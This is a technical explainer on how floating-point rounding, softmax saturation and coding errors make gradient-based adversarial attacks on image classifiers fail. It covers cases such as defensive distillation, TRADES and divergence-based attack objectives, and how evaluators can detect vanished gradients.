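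None of this changes the logit gap at which the gradient underflows, and an attack with an ℓ2 budget fails at a much smaller gap. To compute the gradient's length, the program squares each entry, and in float32 the square of anything below about 2.6 × 10^−23 rounds to zero. If the logits change at a rate of about 1 per unit of pixel value, the computed length is zero once the gap reaches about 52, even though the gradient is not zero. Dividing by that length gives infinities. Programs often add a small constant to the length to prevent this, but with a constant of 10^−10 the steps start to shrink at a gap of about 23.

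Printing the gradient's size at every iteration catches many of these faults. *Defeating Zero Gradients*, a tutorial for the attack library SecML-Torch, does this and comments that "any norm is fine". The largest absolute entry is safer than the Euclidean length because it needs no squaring.

### Zeros from inside the network

Even if a fused loss passes back a good gradient, the layers before it may destroy that gradient. In *Zero gradients when trying to implement FGSM*, a PyTorch user reports an input gradient of all zeros and has tried several losses without success. The model multiplies its last layer's outputs by a constant β, then applies tanh and log-softmax. The inputs to log-softmax therefore lie between −1 and 1, so with ten classes no probability can exceed about 0.45 and the softmax cannot saturate. However, tanh rounds to ±1 in float32 once its input exceeds about 9 in absolute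 value, and its computed derivative, 1 − tanh², is then exactly zero. If β is large, this is probably the cause, and changing the loss would not fix it.

Sometimes the source of the zeros is harder to identify. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger, 2021) studied digit classifiers trained with differential privacy, which clips training gradients and adds noise to them to protect the training data. In three of these models, most gradients were zero and the rest were extremely large. Either inactive ReLU units or very large logits could produce this mixture. Very large logits would saturate the softmax on most images and give strong gradients on the few that the model gets wrong. The study does not distinguish between these two causes, and a fused loss would not help with either.

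### Faults in attack code

The best-known coding error is taking the logarithm of stored probabilities. PyTorch's *torch.nn.functional.log_softmax* documentation warns that computing the softmax and the logarithm separately is "slower and numerically unstable". A forum thread, *Justification for LogSoftmax being better than Log(Softmax)*, suggests multiplying the logits −1, 0 and 1 by a growing factor and comparing the two methods. With a factor of 50, the lowest class should have a log-probability of −100, but in float32 the separate steps give about −99.98 because the stored probability has only a few significant bits. With a factor of 100, the separate steps give −∞, while log_softmax gives −200.

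If a model returns only probabilities, the attacker has to use the stored values. Once a probability has rounded to zero, its logit can't be recovered from it. Setting a minimum probability prevents the infinity but doesn't restore the lost information.

Applying softmax twice is harder to notice. PyTorch's CrossEntropyLoss expects logits and applies log-softmax itself, but it accepts any array of the right shape. The fast gradient sign attack in CleverHans, a widely used attack library, passes the model's output directly to this loss, as the copy in IRT SystemX's *Coverage for robustAI/advertrain/dependencies/cleverhans/fast_gradient_method.py* shows. If the model already ends in softmax, the loss treats its probabilities as logits. With ten classes, the loss is then always between 1.46 and 2.46, so it never looks extreme.

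Applying softmax twice distorts the gradient more than the loss. The logarithm cancels the small factor that one softmax contributes to the gradient, but the factor from the other softmax remains. When a targeted attack starts at p_t = 10^−9, the gradient on the target's logit should be close to −1, but the remaining factor shrinks it to about −10^−9.

Another forum answer, *Logits vs. log-softmax*, points out that applying log-softmax twice gives the same values as applying it once, because log-probabilities differ from logits only by a constant. CrossEntropyLoss is therefore safe to use with a model that ends in log-softmax, but not with one that ends in softmax.

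The CleverHans code also keeps the loss's default setting, which averages over the batch and so divides each image's gradient by the number of images. In a batch of 128, the wrong class's entry underflows at a gap smaller by log 128 ≈ 4.9 than for a single image. An image with a usable gradient on its own can therefore lose it in a batch.

The specific coding errors that Cinà and colleagues list are different. For example, one DeepFool implementation crashes when a label equals the number of classes. A crash is easy to notice, but an attack with a zero gradient runs to the end and makes the image look robust.

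### Lower precision

Running a model in 16 bits saves memory and time but lowers all these thresholds. The table gives the logit above which an unshifted exponential overflows. It also gives the gaps in favour of the correct class at which p_y rounds to 1 and at which the wrong class's exponential underflows.

| Format | Unshifted exponential overflows above | p_y rounds to 1 past a gap of | Wrong class underflows past a gap of |
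|---|---|---|---|
| float16 | 11.1 | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| bfloat16 | 88.7 | 6.2 | 92.2 |
| float32 | 88.7 | 17.3 | 103.3 |
| float64 | 709.8 | 37.4 | 744.4 |

Bfloat16 has nearly the range of float32, so its gradients rarely vanish completely. (Intel's version, which Blanchard and colleagues note has no subnormal numbers, underflows at a gap of 87.3 instead of 92.2.) But the correct class's half of the gradient becomes zero at a gap of 6.2, where p_y is only 0.998, and ordinary models are that confident on many ordinary images. Theoretical analyses also need to treat the two 16-bit formats separately. Yu and colleagues' 2025 analysis takes 2^−10 as the largest rounding error for 16-bit numbers, which suits float16, but the figure for bfloat16 is 2^−7, eight times as large.

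Blanchard and colleagues' worst-case error bound for softmax grows with the number of classes, and in float16 it guarantees no accuracy beyond about 2,048 classes. Language models have far larger vocabularies than that. Typical errors should be much smaller than this bound, growing with the square root of the number of classes if rounding errors behave randomly.

Yu and Xu tested the effect of precision on a CIFAR-10 model trained with TRADES, an adversarial training method. They rescaled the logits at every step to hold the gap at a chosen value, and ran the attack in float16, float32 and float64. The attack failed in all three formats once the gap was large enough, though higher precision let it work at larger gaps. Ordinary PGD, without the rescaling, gave almost the same robust accuracy in each format. But this model's gaps mostly stayed below 10, which is too small to cause underflow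 even in float16, so there is little reason to expect the same result for models with larger gaps.

A common compromise is to run the network in 16 bits and compute the loss in float32. PyTorch's log_softmax has an option to convert the logits before the operation. The conversion restores range but not the digits that the logits have already lost. For example, bfloat16 logits between 16 and 32 are multiples of 0.125, and they are still multiples of 0.125 after conversion. It also can't repair a float16 logit that has overflowed to infinity, because subtracting the largest logit then computes ∞ − ∞.

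The backward pass also has to convert the gradient back to float16. At a gap of 20, the float32 loss gives the wrong class a gradient of 2.1 × 10^−9, which becomes zero in float16. Multiplying the loss by 1,024 before the backward pass raises this entry to 2.1 × 10^−6, which float16 can represent, and the factor doesn't change the sign step. The correct class's entry stays at zero because it was already zero in float32.

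## How has a vanishing gradient made weak models look robust?

When large logit gaps make the gradient round to zero on nearly every correctly classified image, the measured robust accuracy stays close to the ordinary accuracy, however weak the model is. This made defensive distillation, a defence from 2016, look almost unbreakable. The same thing happened with a 2019 CIFAR-10 model whose logit gaps run into the thousands. A milder form of the problem distorts comparisons between ordinary networks.

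### Defensive distillation

Nicolas Papernot and colleagues proposed defensive distillation as a way to harden any feed-forward classifier. It uses softmax with a temperature T, which divides the logits by T before the exponentials, so a high temperature gives flatter probabilities. The defender works in four steps:

1. Train a first network, the teacher, at temperature T.
2. Run the teacher on the training images at the same temperature and keep its probabilities as "soft labels".
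3. Train a second network of the same shape on the soft labels, again at temperature T.
4. Use the second network at temperature 1.

The designers hoped soft labels would reduce overfitting, and with it the network's blind spots. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, their attack succeeded 91% of the time at T = 1, 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100.

Most of this came from the change of temperature in the last step. Training divides the logits by T before comparing the network's output with the labels, so the network learns logits about T times larger. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) measured the mean L1 norm of the logits (the sum of their absolute values) as 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in one distilled at T = 100. Suppose the largest logit exceeds the second largest by 5 after the division by 100, which gives the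 second class a probability of about 0.7%. At temperature 1 the difference is 500 and the second class's probability is about 10^−217. Float32 rounds both that probability and the gradient to zero, while the change of temperature leaves the predicted labels the same.

Several existing attacks, including L-BFGS and DeepFool, failed for this reason. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* describes two ways to fix L-BFGS without changing the model. The attack can either use a loss built on the logits or divide the logits by T again before the softmax. Carlini and Wagner's logit-based attacks reached the chosen wrong label on every image they tried, under all three of their distance measures.

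The zeros probably came from code that worked with softmax outputs already rounded to 0 and 1. Saturation alone doesn't fully explain them, because L-BFGS was running as a targeted attack here, and a fused log-softmax would have given it a logit gradient close to full length even at a gap of 500.

Distillation may also have added a little real robustness. The logit-based ℓ2 attack needed an average distortion of 2.2 on the distilled MNIST network against 1.76 on the ordinary one, and 0.60 against 0.33 on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner call this "slightly worse", which understates an 80% rise on CIFAR-10, but the gain is much smaller than a success rate of 0.5% suggests. Dividing the logits by T did not make the fast gradient sign method work, and they wrote that they could not explain why.

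### Why the saliency-map attack failed

The 0.5% figure came from the designers' own attack, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack. It is designed to change as few pixels as possible, and each step turns one pair of pixels fully on or fully off. For each pair, it computes α, the rate at which the pair raises the target class's output, and β, the rate at which the pair raises the sum of the other outputs. It then picks the pair with the largest −αβ among those with α > 0 and β < 0.

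The "output" can be either the softmax probability or the logit. The designers used probabilities against distilled networks, and their attack failed because the softmax had saturated. The logit version also fails on distilled networks, even though it has no softmax to make the gradient vanish.

Carlini and Wagner attribute the attack's failure to the way it weights changes in the logits. Raising a logit from −100 to −90 leaves that class's probability at practically zero, yet the attack gives this change the same weight as any other. If changing a pixel would raise the target's logit by 10 and the least likely class's logit by 15, the attack will not select it. They argue that distillation magnifies this weakness by making the logits T times larger.

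That argument is incomplete. Multiplying every logit by 100 also multiplies α and β by 100, but their signs and the ranking of the pairs stay the same, so the attack would pick the same pixels. A distilled network must differ from an ordinary one in something besides scale, perhaps in how strongly the logits of unlikely classes react to single pixels. Carlini and Wagner did not test for this.

The repaired attack divides the logits by T before the softmax, takes the gradient of the softmax output, and ranks single pixels by α − β. It reached the target label on 96.4% of images, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. On an ordinary network, the same attack succeeded on only 86% of images and changed more pixels. The attack was tuned for distilled networks, so the comparison doesn't show that distillation makes a network weaker, but it also gives no sign that distillation protects it.

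### Neural level sets

*Controlling Neural Level Sets* (Atzmon et al., 2019) presents a training method that acts directly on the position of the decision boundary. Its CIFAR-10 model classifies 81.30% of clean test images correctly. Yu and Xu plotted the gap Δ between the model's two largest logits and found values up to about 25,000, most of them large enough to make float32 underflow. At gaps in the thousands, even float64 gives a zero gradient.

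Croce and Hein used this model to show that the scale of the logits causes the problem. They ran 100 steps of PGD on cross-entropy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, dividing the logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 before the softmax, and counted the gradient entries equal to zero on correctly classified images. Without division, nearly every entry was zero and the attack did almost nothing. Division alone gave a far more accurate estimate of robustness. Dividing a logit gap of 10,000 by 10, 100 or 1,000 reduces it to 1,000, 100 or 10, and only the last two are below the underflow threshold, so a model like this needs one of the two larger divisors.

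| Attack on the neural-level-sets model | Robust accuracy | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, cross-entropy | 78.94% | Croce and Hein |
| PGD, cross-entropy | 79.12% | Yu and Xu |
| PGD, logit-margin loss | 40.07% | Yu and Xu |
| Square Attack (no gradients) | 47.99% | Croce and Hein |
| AutoAttack | 40.22% | Croce and Hein |

AutoAttack is Croce and Hein's ensemble of four attacks, which counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. Yu and Xu used the same number of steps, momentum and step-size schedule for both losses, so the 39-point difference in their results comes from the loss alone.

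Croce and Hein's 78.94% is suspicious in itself because they got the same figure, to two decimals, with three step sizes between a tenth of the budget and twice the budget, with and without momentum, and with their own variant of PGD, which adjusts its step size as it runs. In a working attack, these choices change the result by at least a few tenths of a point. Here the attack probably succeeded only on the few images with small gaps and never moved the rest, so the step size made no difference to them.

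The model's designers reported 43.17% robust accuracy, only three points above AutoAttack's figure. The model is therefore a good example of how the default attack can hide weaknesses, but the published claim was nearly right. The claim for their MNIST model was further off, as they reported 97.35% and AutoAttack gives 90.85%. PGD on cross-entropy gives about 99% for that model.

### Zero loss in ordinary networks

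Lee and Chandrakasan also looked for this fault in ordinary classifiers trained without any defence. In their small unregularised CIFAR-10 network, the average logit gap was 7.2 on images where the fast gradient sign method succeeded and 18.7 where it failed. The input gradient was about 60 times shorter on the failures.

They also found a sign that the attack failures did not reflect robustness. They trained a second network from the same starting weights, but with weight decay, which penalises large weights. Adversarial images built on this second network reduced the first network's accuracy to 13.22%, while images built on the first network itself reduced it to 14.04%. An attacker with full access to a model should do better than one working from a substitute. The difference is less than a percentage point, so it is weak evidence on its own.

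Lee and Chandrakasan's repair, a second attack aimed at the runner-up class, lowered accuracy much more for some attacks than for others. At a budget of 4/255, the accuracy of a wide residual network trained on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, fell from 19.78% to 3.36% under the fast gradient sign method, but only from 2.02% to 0.40% under PGD. Part of the larger fall may come from the extra attempt, since the repaired fast gradient sign method got two tries and the original got one. Lee and Chandrakasan gave PGD additional random starts to keep the comparison fair, but the fast gradient sign method has no random start.

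Anything that makes the logits larger makes the numerical error worse. For the small CIFAR-10 network under PGD with an ℓ2 budget of 1.0, fixing the error lowered measured accuracy under attack by 3.8 points. With four times as many units per layer, the drop was 19.6 points. Weight decay reduced the drop to 2.1 points.

This matters most when researchers compare models. Under the same kind of attack, a network 16 times wider than the smallest one seemed about 10 points more robust. After Lee and Chandrakasan corrected for zero loss and for the kinks in ReLU and max-pooling layers, the advantage was 0.41 points. They also pruned a large residual network over nine rounds, removing a quarter of the remaining weights each time, and its robust accuracy appeared to drop by more than 25 points. The corrected drop was under one point, because the unpruned network had never been robust and pruning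 had only exposed its weakness.

The corrections made much less difference to adversarially trained networks. A residual network trained on PGD examples went from 65.58% to 64.82% with all of the corrections applied. The fault therefore most affects networks that were not trained to be robust and defences that enlarge the logits as a side effect.

### Instance-reweighted training: a different cause

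Geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training (GAIRAT) gives more weight to images near the decision boundary, measured by how few PGD steps change the predicted label. Its designers reported 53.76% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20 steps of PGD. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (Hitaj, Masi and colleagues, 2021) reports 43.89% for a retrained model when the attack multiplied its logits by 10.

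They attribute the drop to the return of gradients that had been masked, and cite Croce and Hein's plot as showing fewer zeros when the logits are multiplied. But Croce and Hein divided the logits. Multiplying by 10 makes the softmax more saturated on a correctly classified image, so it can't fix underflow.

A change in the gradient's direction is the more likely explanation. If two wrong classes have logits 0.2 apart, their weights in the cross-entropy gradient differ by a factor of 1.2. Multiplying the logits by 10 raises that factor to 7.4, so the attack concentrates on the wrong class with the highest logit, much as it would with a logit-margin loss.

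Two other models showed the opposite effect. When their logits were multiplied by 10, measured accuracy rose from 46.73% to 52.61% for ordinary adversarial training, and from 46.79% to 68.63% for "friendly" adversarial training, which uses milder adversarial images. If their logit gaps resemble those of the TRADES model, which are mostly below 10, the multiplication pushes many of them past 17, where float32 loses the correct class's half of the gradient. In that case, the multiplication by Hitaj and colleagues caused the numerical fault in these two models, while exposing a different weakness in the TRADES model.

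### How to detect the fault

An evaluator can check for a vanished gradient by counting the zeros and NaNs in each image's raw input gradient. The count should come before the sign step, because some sign functions turn NaN into 0. It should include only correctly classified images, since misclassified ones have strong gradients and hide the problem. Averages can hide it too. In Lee and Chandrakasan's network, the images on which the attack failed had an average loss of 0.0011 and an average gradient length of 0.034. Those values look small but usable, yet many of the individual losses were effectively zero. The count can't detect a gradient that has lost only its correct-class half, because the remaining entries are nonzero, though they may point the wrong way. It also can't identify the cause of the zeros, because inactive ReLU units produce them too.

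Evaluators should record the starting loss, and preferably the logit gap as well. In float32 the loss is zero for every gap above about 17, so it can't distinguish a gap of 20 from one of 20,000. With the gap, an evaluator can tell whether half of the gradient has vanished or all of it. If the code applies softmax twice, a normal-looking loss is weak evidence that the gradient is intact.

One way to test for a vanishing gradient is to rescale the logits and repeat the attack. The scaling has to come before the softmax, because multiplying the loss can't restore probabilities that have already rounded to zero. The evaluator should try factors above and below 1 and keep the lowest accuracy. For the small network in Lee and Chandrakasan's study, dividing the logits by 10, 50 or 100 lowered accuracy under the fast gradient sign method from 14.04% to between 3.5% and 4.5%, so the exact factor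 mattered little there. A drop shows that the first attack was too weak, but as GAIRAT illustrates, it doesn't show that rounding was the cause. Rescaling doesn't help if the layers before the logits destroy the gradient.

**An attack that needs no gradient can reveal a problem with PGD's gradients.** Square Attack changes square patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that help. SPSA estimates the slope by comparing the loss at random nearby points. If either beats PGD, something is wrong with PGD's gradients. Square Attack beat PGD on 7 of the 28 CIFAR-10 models in Croce and Hein's main ℓ∞ comparison. PGD's gradients can still be faulty when neither attack beats it, as the following results from Croce and Hein and from Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, show.

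| CIFAR-10 model | PGD, cross-entropy | No gradients | AutoAttack | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues, no adversarial training | 89.48% | 35.82% | 0.00% | Croce and Hein |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 59.09% | 64.22% | 29.35% | Croce and Hein |
| Feature scattering | 67.5% | 67% | 39% | Gomes |
| GAIRAT, with extra training data | 66.5% | 70% | 58.5% | Gomes |
| Clipped training gradients | 11.5% | 41% | 0% | Gomes |

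Only the model from Pang and colleagues clearly fails the check, and even there the gradient-free attack leaves robust accuracy at 36%, while AutoAttack reduces it to zero. The other four pass or nearly pass, although AutoAttack lowers their accuracy by 8 to 30 points more than PGD does. Neither study counted zero gradients in these models, so rounding may not explain the results for some of them. The choice of loss also matters for gradient-free attacks, because a search that compares cross-entropy values will find no differences if they have all rounded to zero.

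Gomes also lists some quicker warning signs, such as a large difference between the results of a single-step attack and a multi-step attack. This sign works for networks whose loss surface is badly curved, but it misses vanishing gradients because they stop both attacks equally. Yu and Xu measured 79.83% accuracy under the fast gradient sign method and 79.79% under PGD on what appears to be the neural-level-sets model. (The caption names the TRADES model, but the numbers don't fit it.) Removing the perturbation budget is a better test for vanishing gradients, because a working attack should then bring accuracy to zero, which an attack with no gradient can't do. The test still misses other kinds of masking. Gomes ran it on three of the five models in the table, and all three fell to 0%.

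### What current tools check

Since September 2021, AutoAttack has included automatic checks that flag models for which its standard version may be unsuitable or insufficient. One checks for zero gradients, but only at the start of the attack, so it can miss gradients that vanish later. For confident, correctly classified images, the start is usually the right place to check, because the logit gap is largest there in an untargeted attack.

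The SecML-Torch tutorial uses recorded losses and gradient norms to diagnose a distilled MNIST network. PGD with 200 steps and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 leaves robust accuracy at 100%. Accuracy falls to 0% when the attack replaces cross-entropy with a difference of logits, or when adversarial images made against the teacher network are used on the distilled one. The demonstration uses only three images, so it illustrates the method but doesn't measure how often it works. The user has to plot the recorded values and notice that the gradient is zero, because the library doesn't flag it.

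## How do KL and other divergence objectives behave?

A divergence attack pushes the model's prediction away from its prediction on the clean image, instead of away from a label. The most common choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Only one of its two directions has a bounded gradient with respect to the logits. In both, the gradient is exactly zero at the clean image, so the attack can't start there.

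### Two directions of one divergence

Let p be the softmax probabilities on the clean image, which stay fixed during the attack, and q those on the perturbed image, whose logits are z. The two divergences are

KL(p‖q) = Σ_i p_i log(p_i/q_i)

KL(q‖p) = Σ_i q_i log(q_i/p_i)

KL(p‖q) and KL(q‖p) are both zero when p = q and positive otherwise. Amos (2026), in *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions*, calls the first the forward KL and the second the reverse KL.

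The forward KL equals the cross-entropy −Σ_i p_i log q_i minus the entropy of p. The attack can't change that entropy, so the forward KL is equivalent to cross-entropy with the clean prediction p as a soft label. If p is one-hot, it is exactly −log q_y. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) proves the same equivalence for a model that learns from a teacher's clean predictions.

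The best-known use is TRADES, which Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. Its training loss is the cross-entropy on the clean image plus β times the largest divergence an attack can find within the budget. The divergence term needs no label, so it also works on unlabelled images. Zhang and colleagues allow either direction of the KL, and papers differ in which they use. For example, *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) writes the TRADES term as the reverse KL. The argument order of PyTorch's kl_div function is also confusing, because the function takes the perturbed log-probabilities first and the clean probabilities second but returns the forward KL.

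Because KL divergence doesn't use the label, a KL attack can push an image deeper into its correct class. Suppose the clean prediction is (0.6, 0.4) and the first class is correct. Moving to (0.99, 0.01) gives a forward KL of 1.18, although the model is now more confident in the right answer. Moving to (0.4, 0.6) causes a mistake, but the forward KL is only 0.08. This may be one reason why an earlier study, cited in *LTD* (Chen and Lee, 2021), got better robust accuracy from TRADES when it generated the adversarial images with cross-entropy.

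### The two gradients

The derivative of softmax is ∂q_i/∂z_j = q_i(1[i=j] − q_j), where 1[i=j] is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. For the forward KL, the chain rule gives, as *LK Losses* (2026) sets out line by line,

∂KL(p‖q)/∂z_j = −Σ_i (p_i/q_i) · q_i(1[i=j] − q_j) = −p_j + q_j Σ_i p_i = q_j − p_j

The q_i from softmax cancels the 1/q_i from the logarithm, as with cross-entropy, so the gradient is q − p, whose length is at most √2.

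For the reverse KL, the derivative of q_i log(q_i/p_i) with respect to q_i is log(q_i/p_i) + 1. Multiplying by the softmax derivative and summing over i removes the 1 and leaves

∂KL(q‖p)/∂z_j = q_j · (log(q_j/p_j) − KL(q‖p))

*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) derives the same formula with the letters p and q swapped.

This gradient has no upper bound. If the clean prediction gives class j almost no probability and the attack raises q_j to 1/2, the class's component is roughly ¼ log(1/p_j). The growth is slow, from about 6 at p_j = 10^−10 to about 12 at 10^−20. Amos proves that the same gradient can be written without any probabilities from the clean image:

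∂KL(q‖p)/∂z_j = q_j · (a_j − Σ_i q_i a_i)

Here a_j is the change in logit j from its value on the clean image. The gradient can therefore be large only after the attack has moved the logits a long way, and it is finite whenever the logits are finite. A sign step discards the gradient's magnitude anyway.

Neither direction of KL solves the saturation problem. If an attack on a two-class model has reduced the logit gap from 20 on the clean image to 15, the wrong class's gradient entry is 3.0 × 10^−7 for the forward KL and 1.5 × 10^−6 for the reverse KL, compared with 3.1 × 10^−7 for cross-entropy.

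### An example with a near-zero probability

Suppose the clean prediction is (0.9, 0.1, p_3) with a tiny p_3, and the attack has reached q = (0.4, 0.1, 0.5).

| p_3 | Forward KL | Its gradient | Reverse KL | Its gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^−10 | 0.73 | (−0.5, 0, 0.5) | 10.8 | (−4.7, −1.1, 5.7) |
| 10^−20 | 0.73 | (−0.5, 0, 0.5) | 22.4 | (−9.3, −2.2, 11.5) |
| Rounded to 0 | 0.73, or NaN in careless code | (−0.5, 0, 0.5), if the code handles the zero | ∞ | (−∞, −∞, NaN) |

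The two gradients also differ in direction. The forward KL does not change the second class's logit because that class's probability hasn't changed, while the reverse KL lowers that logit.

The last row depends on how the program treats zeros. Mathematically, 0 · log 0 counts as 0 because x log x approaches 0 as x does, but code evaluates it as NaN, so one zero in p can turn the whole forward KL into NaN. Many libraries provide xlogy, which returns 0 in this case. Masking out the bad term afterwards repairs the loss but not always the gradient, because backpropagation can still multiply the mask's zero by the infinite slope of the logarithm. Replacing the zero before taking the logarithm is safer.

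The reverse KL contains the term 0.5 · log(0.5/0), which is infinite, and no convention makes it finite. But p_3 is zero only because of rounding. A fused log-softmax gives log p_3 a finite value, such as −110, which makes the reverse KL finite. It also fixes the forward KL, because 0 · (−110 − log 0.5) is 0. Amos's example code uses a fused log-softmax for both sets of logits.

### Zero gradient at the clean image

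At the clean image q = p, so the forward gradient q − p is zero. The reverse gradient is also zero, because KL(q‖p) and every log(q_j/p_j) are zero. A divergence has its minimum where the two predictions agree, and a smooth function has zero gradient at its minimum, so PGD does not move from the clean image.

This zero is mathematically exact. It occurs on every image, however unsure the model is, and higher precision or smaller logits would not remove it.

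Real code doesn't always return the zero, though. Maaz (2026), in *Property-Based Testing for Robust Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, explains that a program may compute p with softmax but compute q in the backward pass by exponentiating a log-softmax. The two results can differ in their last digits even when the logits are identical. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, call this error Softmax Cancellation and find that it makes a student network drift away from its teacher. In an attack, a sign step would turn even this tiny error into a full-sized move. An attack that mistakenly starts at the clean image may therefore seem to work, even though rounding errors determine the direction of its first step.

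Rounding also makes the gradient less accurate close to the clean image. The gradient entry for the correct class, q_y − p_y, is a difference between two nearly equal numbers. If a small perturbation has changed a two-class logit gap by 0.001, this entry starts rounding to zero in float32 when the gap reaches about 10, compared with about 17 for cross-entropy. Bfloat16 numbers between 0.5 and 1 are 0.004 apart, so in bfloat16 the entry usually rounds to zero even when the model's confidence is low.

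Rounding error also affects the loss value. When p is close to q, each term of the forward KL is roughly p_i − q_i. These differences cancel in the sum, leaving only a small remainder that depends on their squares. If two probabilities of 0.5 each change by 10^−4, the forward KL is 2 × 10^−8, about the size of the rounding errors in float32 log-probabilities. This matters for attacks that compare loss values to choose a step size or decide which image to keep.

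Amos avoids these subtractions by working from the logit changes and using expm1 and log1p. The method suits only nearly equal predictions. With clean logits (−50, 0) and perturbed logits (50, 0), it computes an exponential near e^100, which overflows in float32. An attack would have to switch back to ordinary subtraction as the perturbed predictions moved away from the clean ones, so only its first steps would benefit.

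### Random starts and power iteration

TRADES adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to every pixel before the first step, so that the gradient is no longer zero. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues followed this with 10 sign steps of 0.007 each, inside an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031.

That gradient is also more useful than the noise that produced it. For a small perturbation r, the divergence is approximately

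D(r) ≈ ½ rᵀHr, with H = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J

where J is the logit Jacobian and diag(p) is the matrix with p on its diagonal. H is the same for both directions of KL. The gradient at r is about Hr, and multiplying by H strengthens the parts of the noise to which the prediction is most sensitive.

Virtual adversarial training uses H more directly. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017) designed the method, in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, mainly for learning from partly labelled data. It trains a model to keep its prediction unchanged under the worst small perturbation. With an ℓ2 budget ε, the perturbation that maximises rᵀHr lies along the dominant eigenvector of H, the direction that H stretches most. Power iteration finds it without ever computing H:

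1. Draw a random vector v of length 1.
2. Compute the gradient of the divergence at the clean image plus ξv, where ξ is a very small number. This gradient is about ξHv.
3. Divide the gradient by its length to get a new v.
4. Repeat the last two steps if necessary, then perturb the image by εv.

Each round multiplies v by H, which increases the dominant eigenvector's share of v. Estimating Hv normally takes the difference between two gradients. One of these is the gradient at the clean image, which is known to be zero (the same zero that stops PGD), so only the other has to be computed.

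Miyato and colleagues found that a single round was enough. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labelled images, their method had a test error of 14.87%, compared with 18.56% for training with random perturbations. The difference shows that the direction of the perturbation matters for training, but both errors are on clean images, so they don't measure robustness.

The choice of ξ = 10^−6 looks risky in float32. The entries of a random unit vector v with 3,072 entries have a typical size of 0.018, so ξv changes a pixel by about 2 × 10^−8. Float32 numbers between 0.5 and 1 are 6 × 10^−8 apart, so most pixels in that range wouldn't change. Much of the computed gradient could then be rounding error. The gradient would still be a combination of the logits' gradients, so it would probably be a better direction than pure noise. This might explain why the method worked. A larger ξ, such as 10^−3, would be safer.

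### When TRADES training goes wrong

TRADES usually remains fairly robust under stronger attacks. Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model, trained with β = 6, had 56.61% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD, and Chen and Lee list it at 53.08% under AutoAttack.

Some training runs do much worse. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained a small residual network (ResNet-18) on the 100-class CIFAR-100 dataset, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and a learning rate of 0.1. They trained ten models per setting, each with a different random seed, and called a model unstable if its accuracy was at least 8 percentage points higher under 10-step PGD than under the gradient-free Square Attack.

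| β | Unstable, batch size 128 | Unstable, batch size 256 | Unstable, batch size 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 3 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 6 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

At β = 3 and a batch size of 256, the unstable models averaged 27.6% accuracy under PGD but 12.9% under AutoAttack, while the stable ones averaged 24.4% and 20.1%. Choosing a model by PGD accuracy would therefore have favored the unstable ones, even though they were less accurate under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10 with the same batch size, one of six models was unstable at β = 1, and none were at β = 3 or 6.

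The cause appears to be the training rather than rounding in the attack. Li and colleagues measured how much further the cross-entropy could rise within the budget if it continued along its current slope. This quantity is zero when the gradient is zero, but it rose sharply in the unstable models. The gradients at successive attack steps also pointed in less similar directions, which suggests a jagged loss surface. Changing the loss made little difference. On one unstable model, accuracy was 19.2% under an attack on cross-entropy and 18.9% under an attack on a ratio of logit differences, which saturation doesn't affect. Square Attack reduced it to 12.2%.

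Li and colleagues think the model learns to defeat the particular attack used in training. In some epochs it classified the attacked training images more accurately than the clean ones. When the instability began, the gradient of the KL term with respect to the weights spiked repeatedly, while the gradient of the cross-entropy term stayed fairly steady. This fits their explanation, although it comes from a single run.

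Their remedy is to check the convergence measure after every epoch. If it exceeds a threshold, they add Gaussian noise to the training images in the first ten batches of the next epoch. They never select a model from an epoch above the threshold. With the same seeds as the unstable runs, the repaired models averaged 24.5% under PGD and 20.0% under AutoAttack, almost the same as the stable ones. The noise is meant to disturb training enough to move the weights out of a bad region, which is a different purpose from that of the noise at the start of a TRADES attack.

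They conclude that ordinary TRADES should not be fully trusted as a baseline for problems with several classes. That is too broad for β = 6, where they found at most one unstable model in ten, but the warning is well founded for small β. At β = 1, all three models were still unstable when they lowered the learning rate during training, as is common, with 28.8% accuracy under PGD and 4.8% under AutoAttack.

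Chen and Lee found an even larger failure when they combined TRADES with soft labels from a teacher network. At a teacher temperature of 5, the model's accuracy under AutoAttack was 55.09%. At 15, it was 0%, even though the model classified 94.72% of clean images correctly and its robust accuracy during training was close to 100%. They compare this with defensive distillation, but large logits are probably not the cause, because they kept the student's temperature fixed and a higher teacher temperature gives flatter labels.

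Flat predictions weaken the KL term. If a ten-class model gives its top class a probability of 0.19 and every other class 0.09, swapping the top class's probability with another's changes the label but produces a KL divergence of only 0.07, so training penalizes the swap only slightly. This could explain why the model isn't robust, but not why the training attack failed to reveal it.

### The Jensen–Shannon divergence

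The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares both predictions with their average, m = (p + q)/2:

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)

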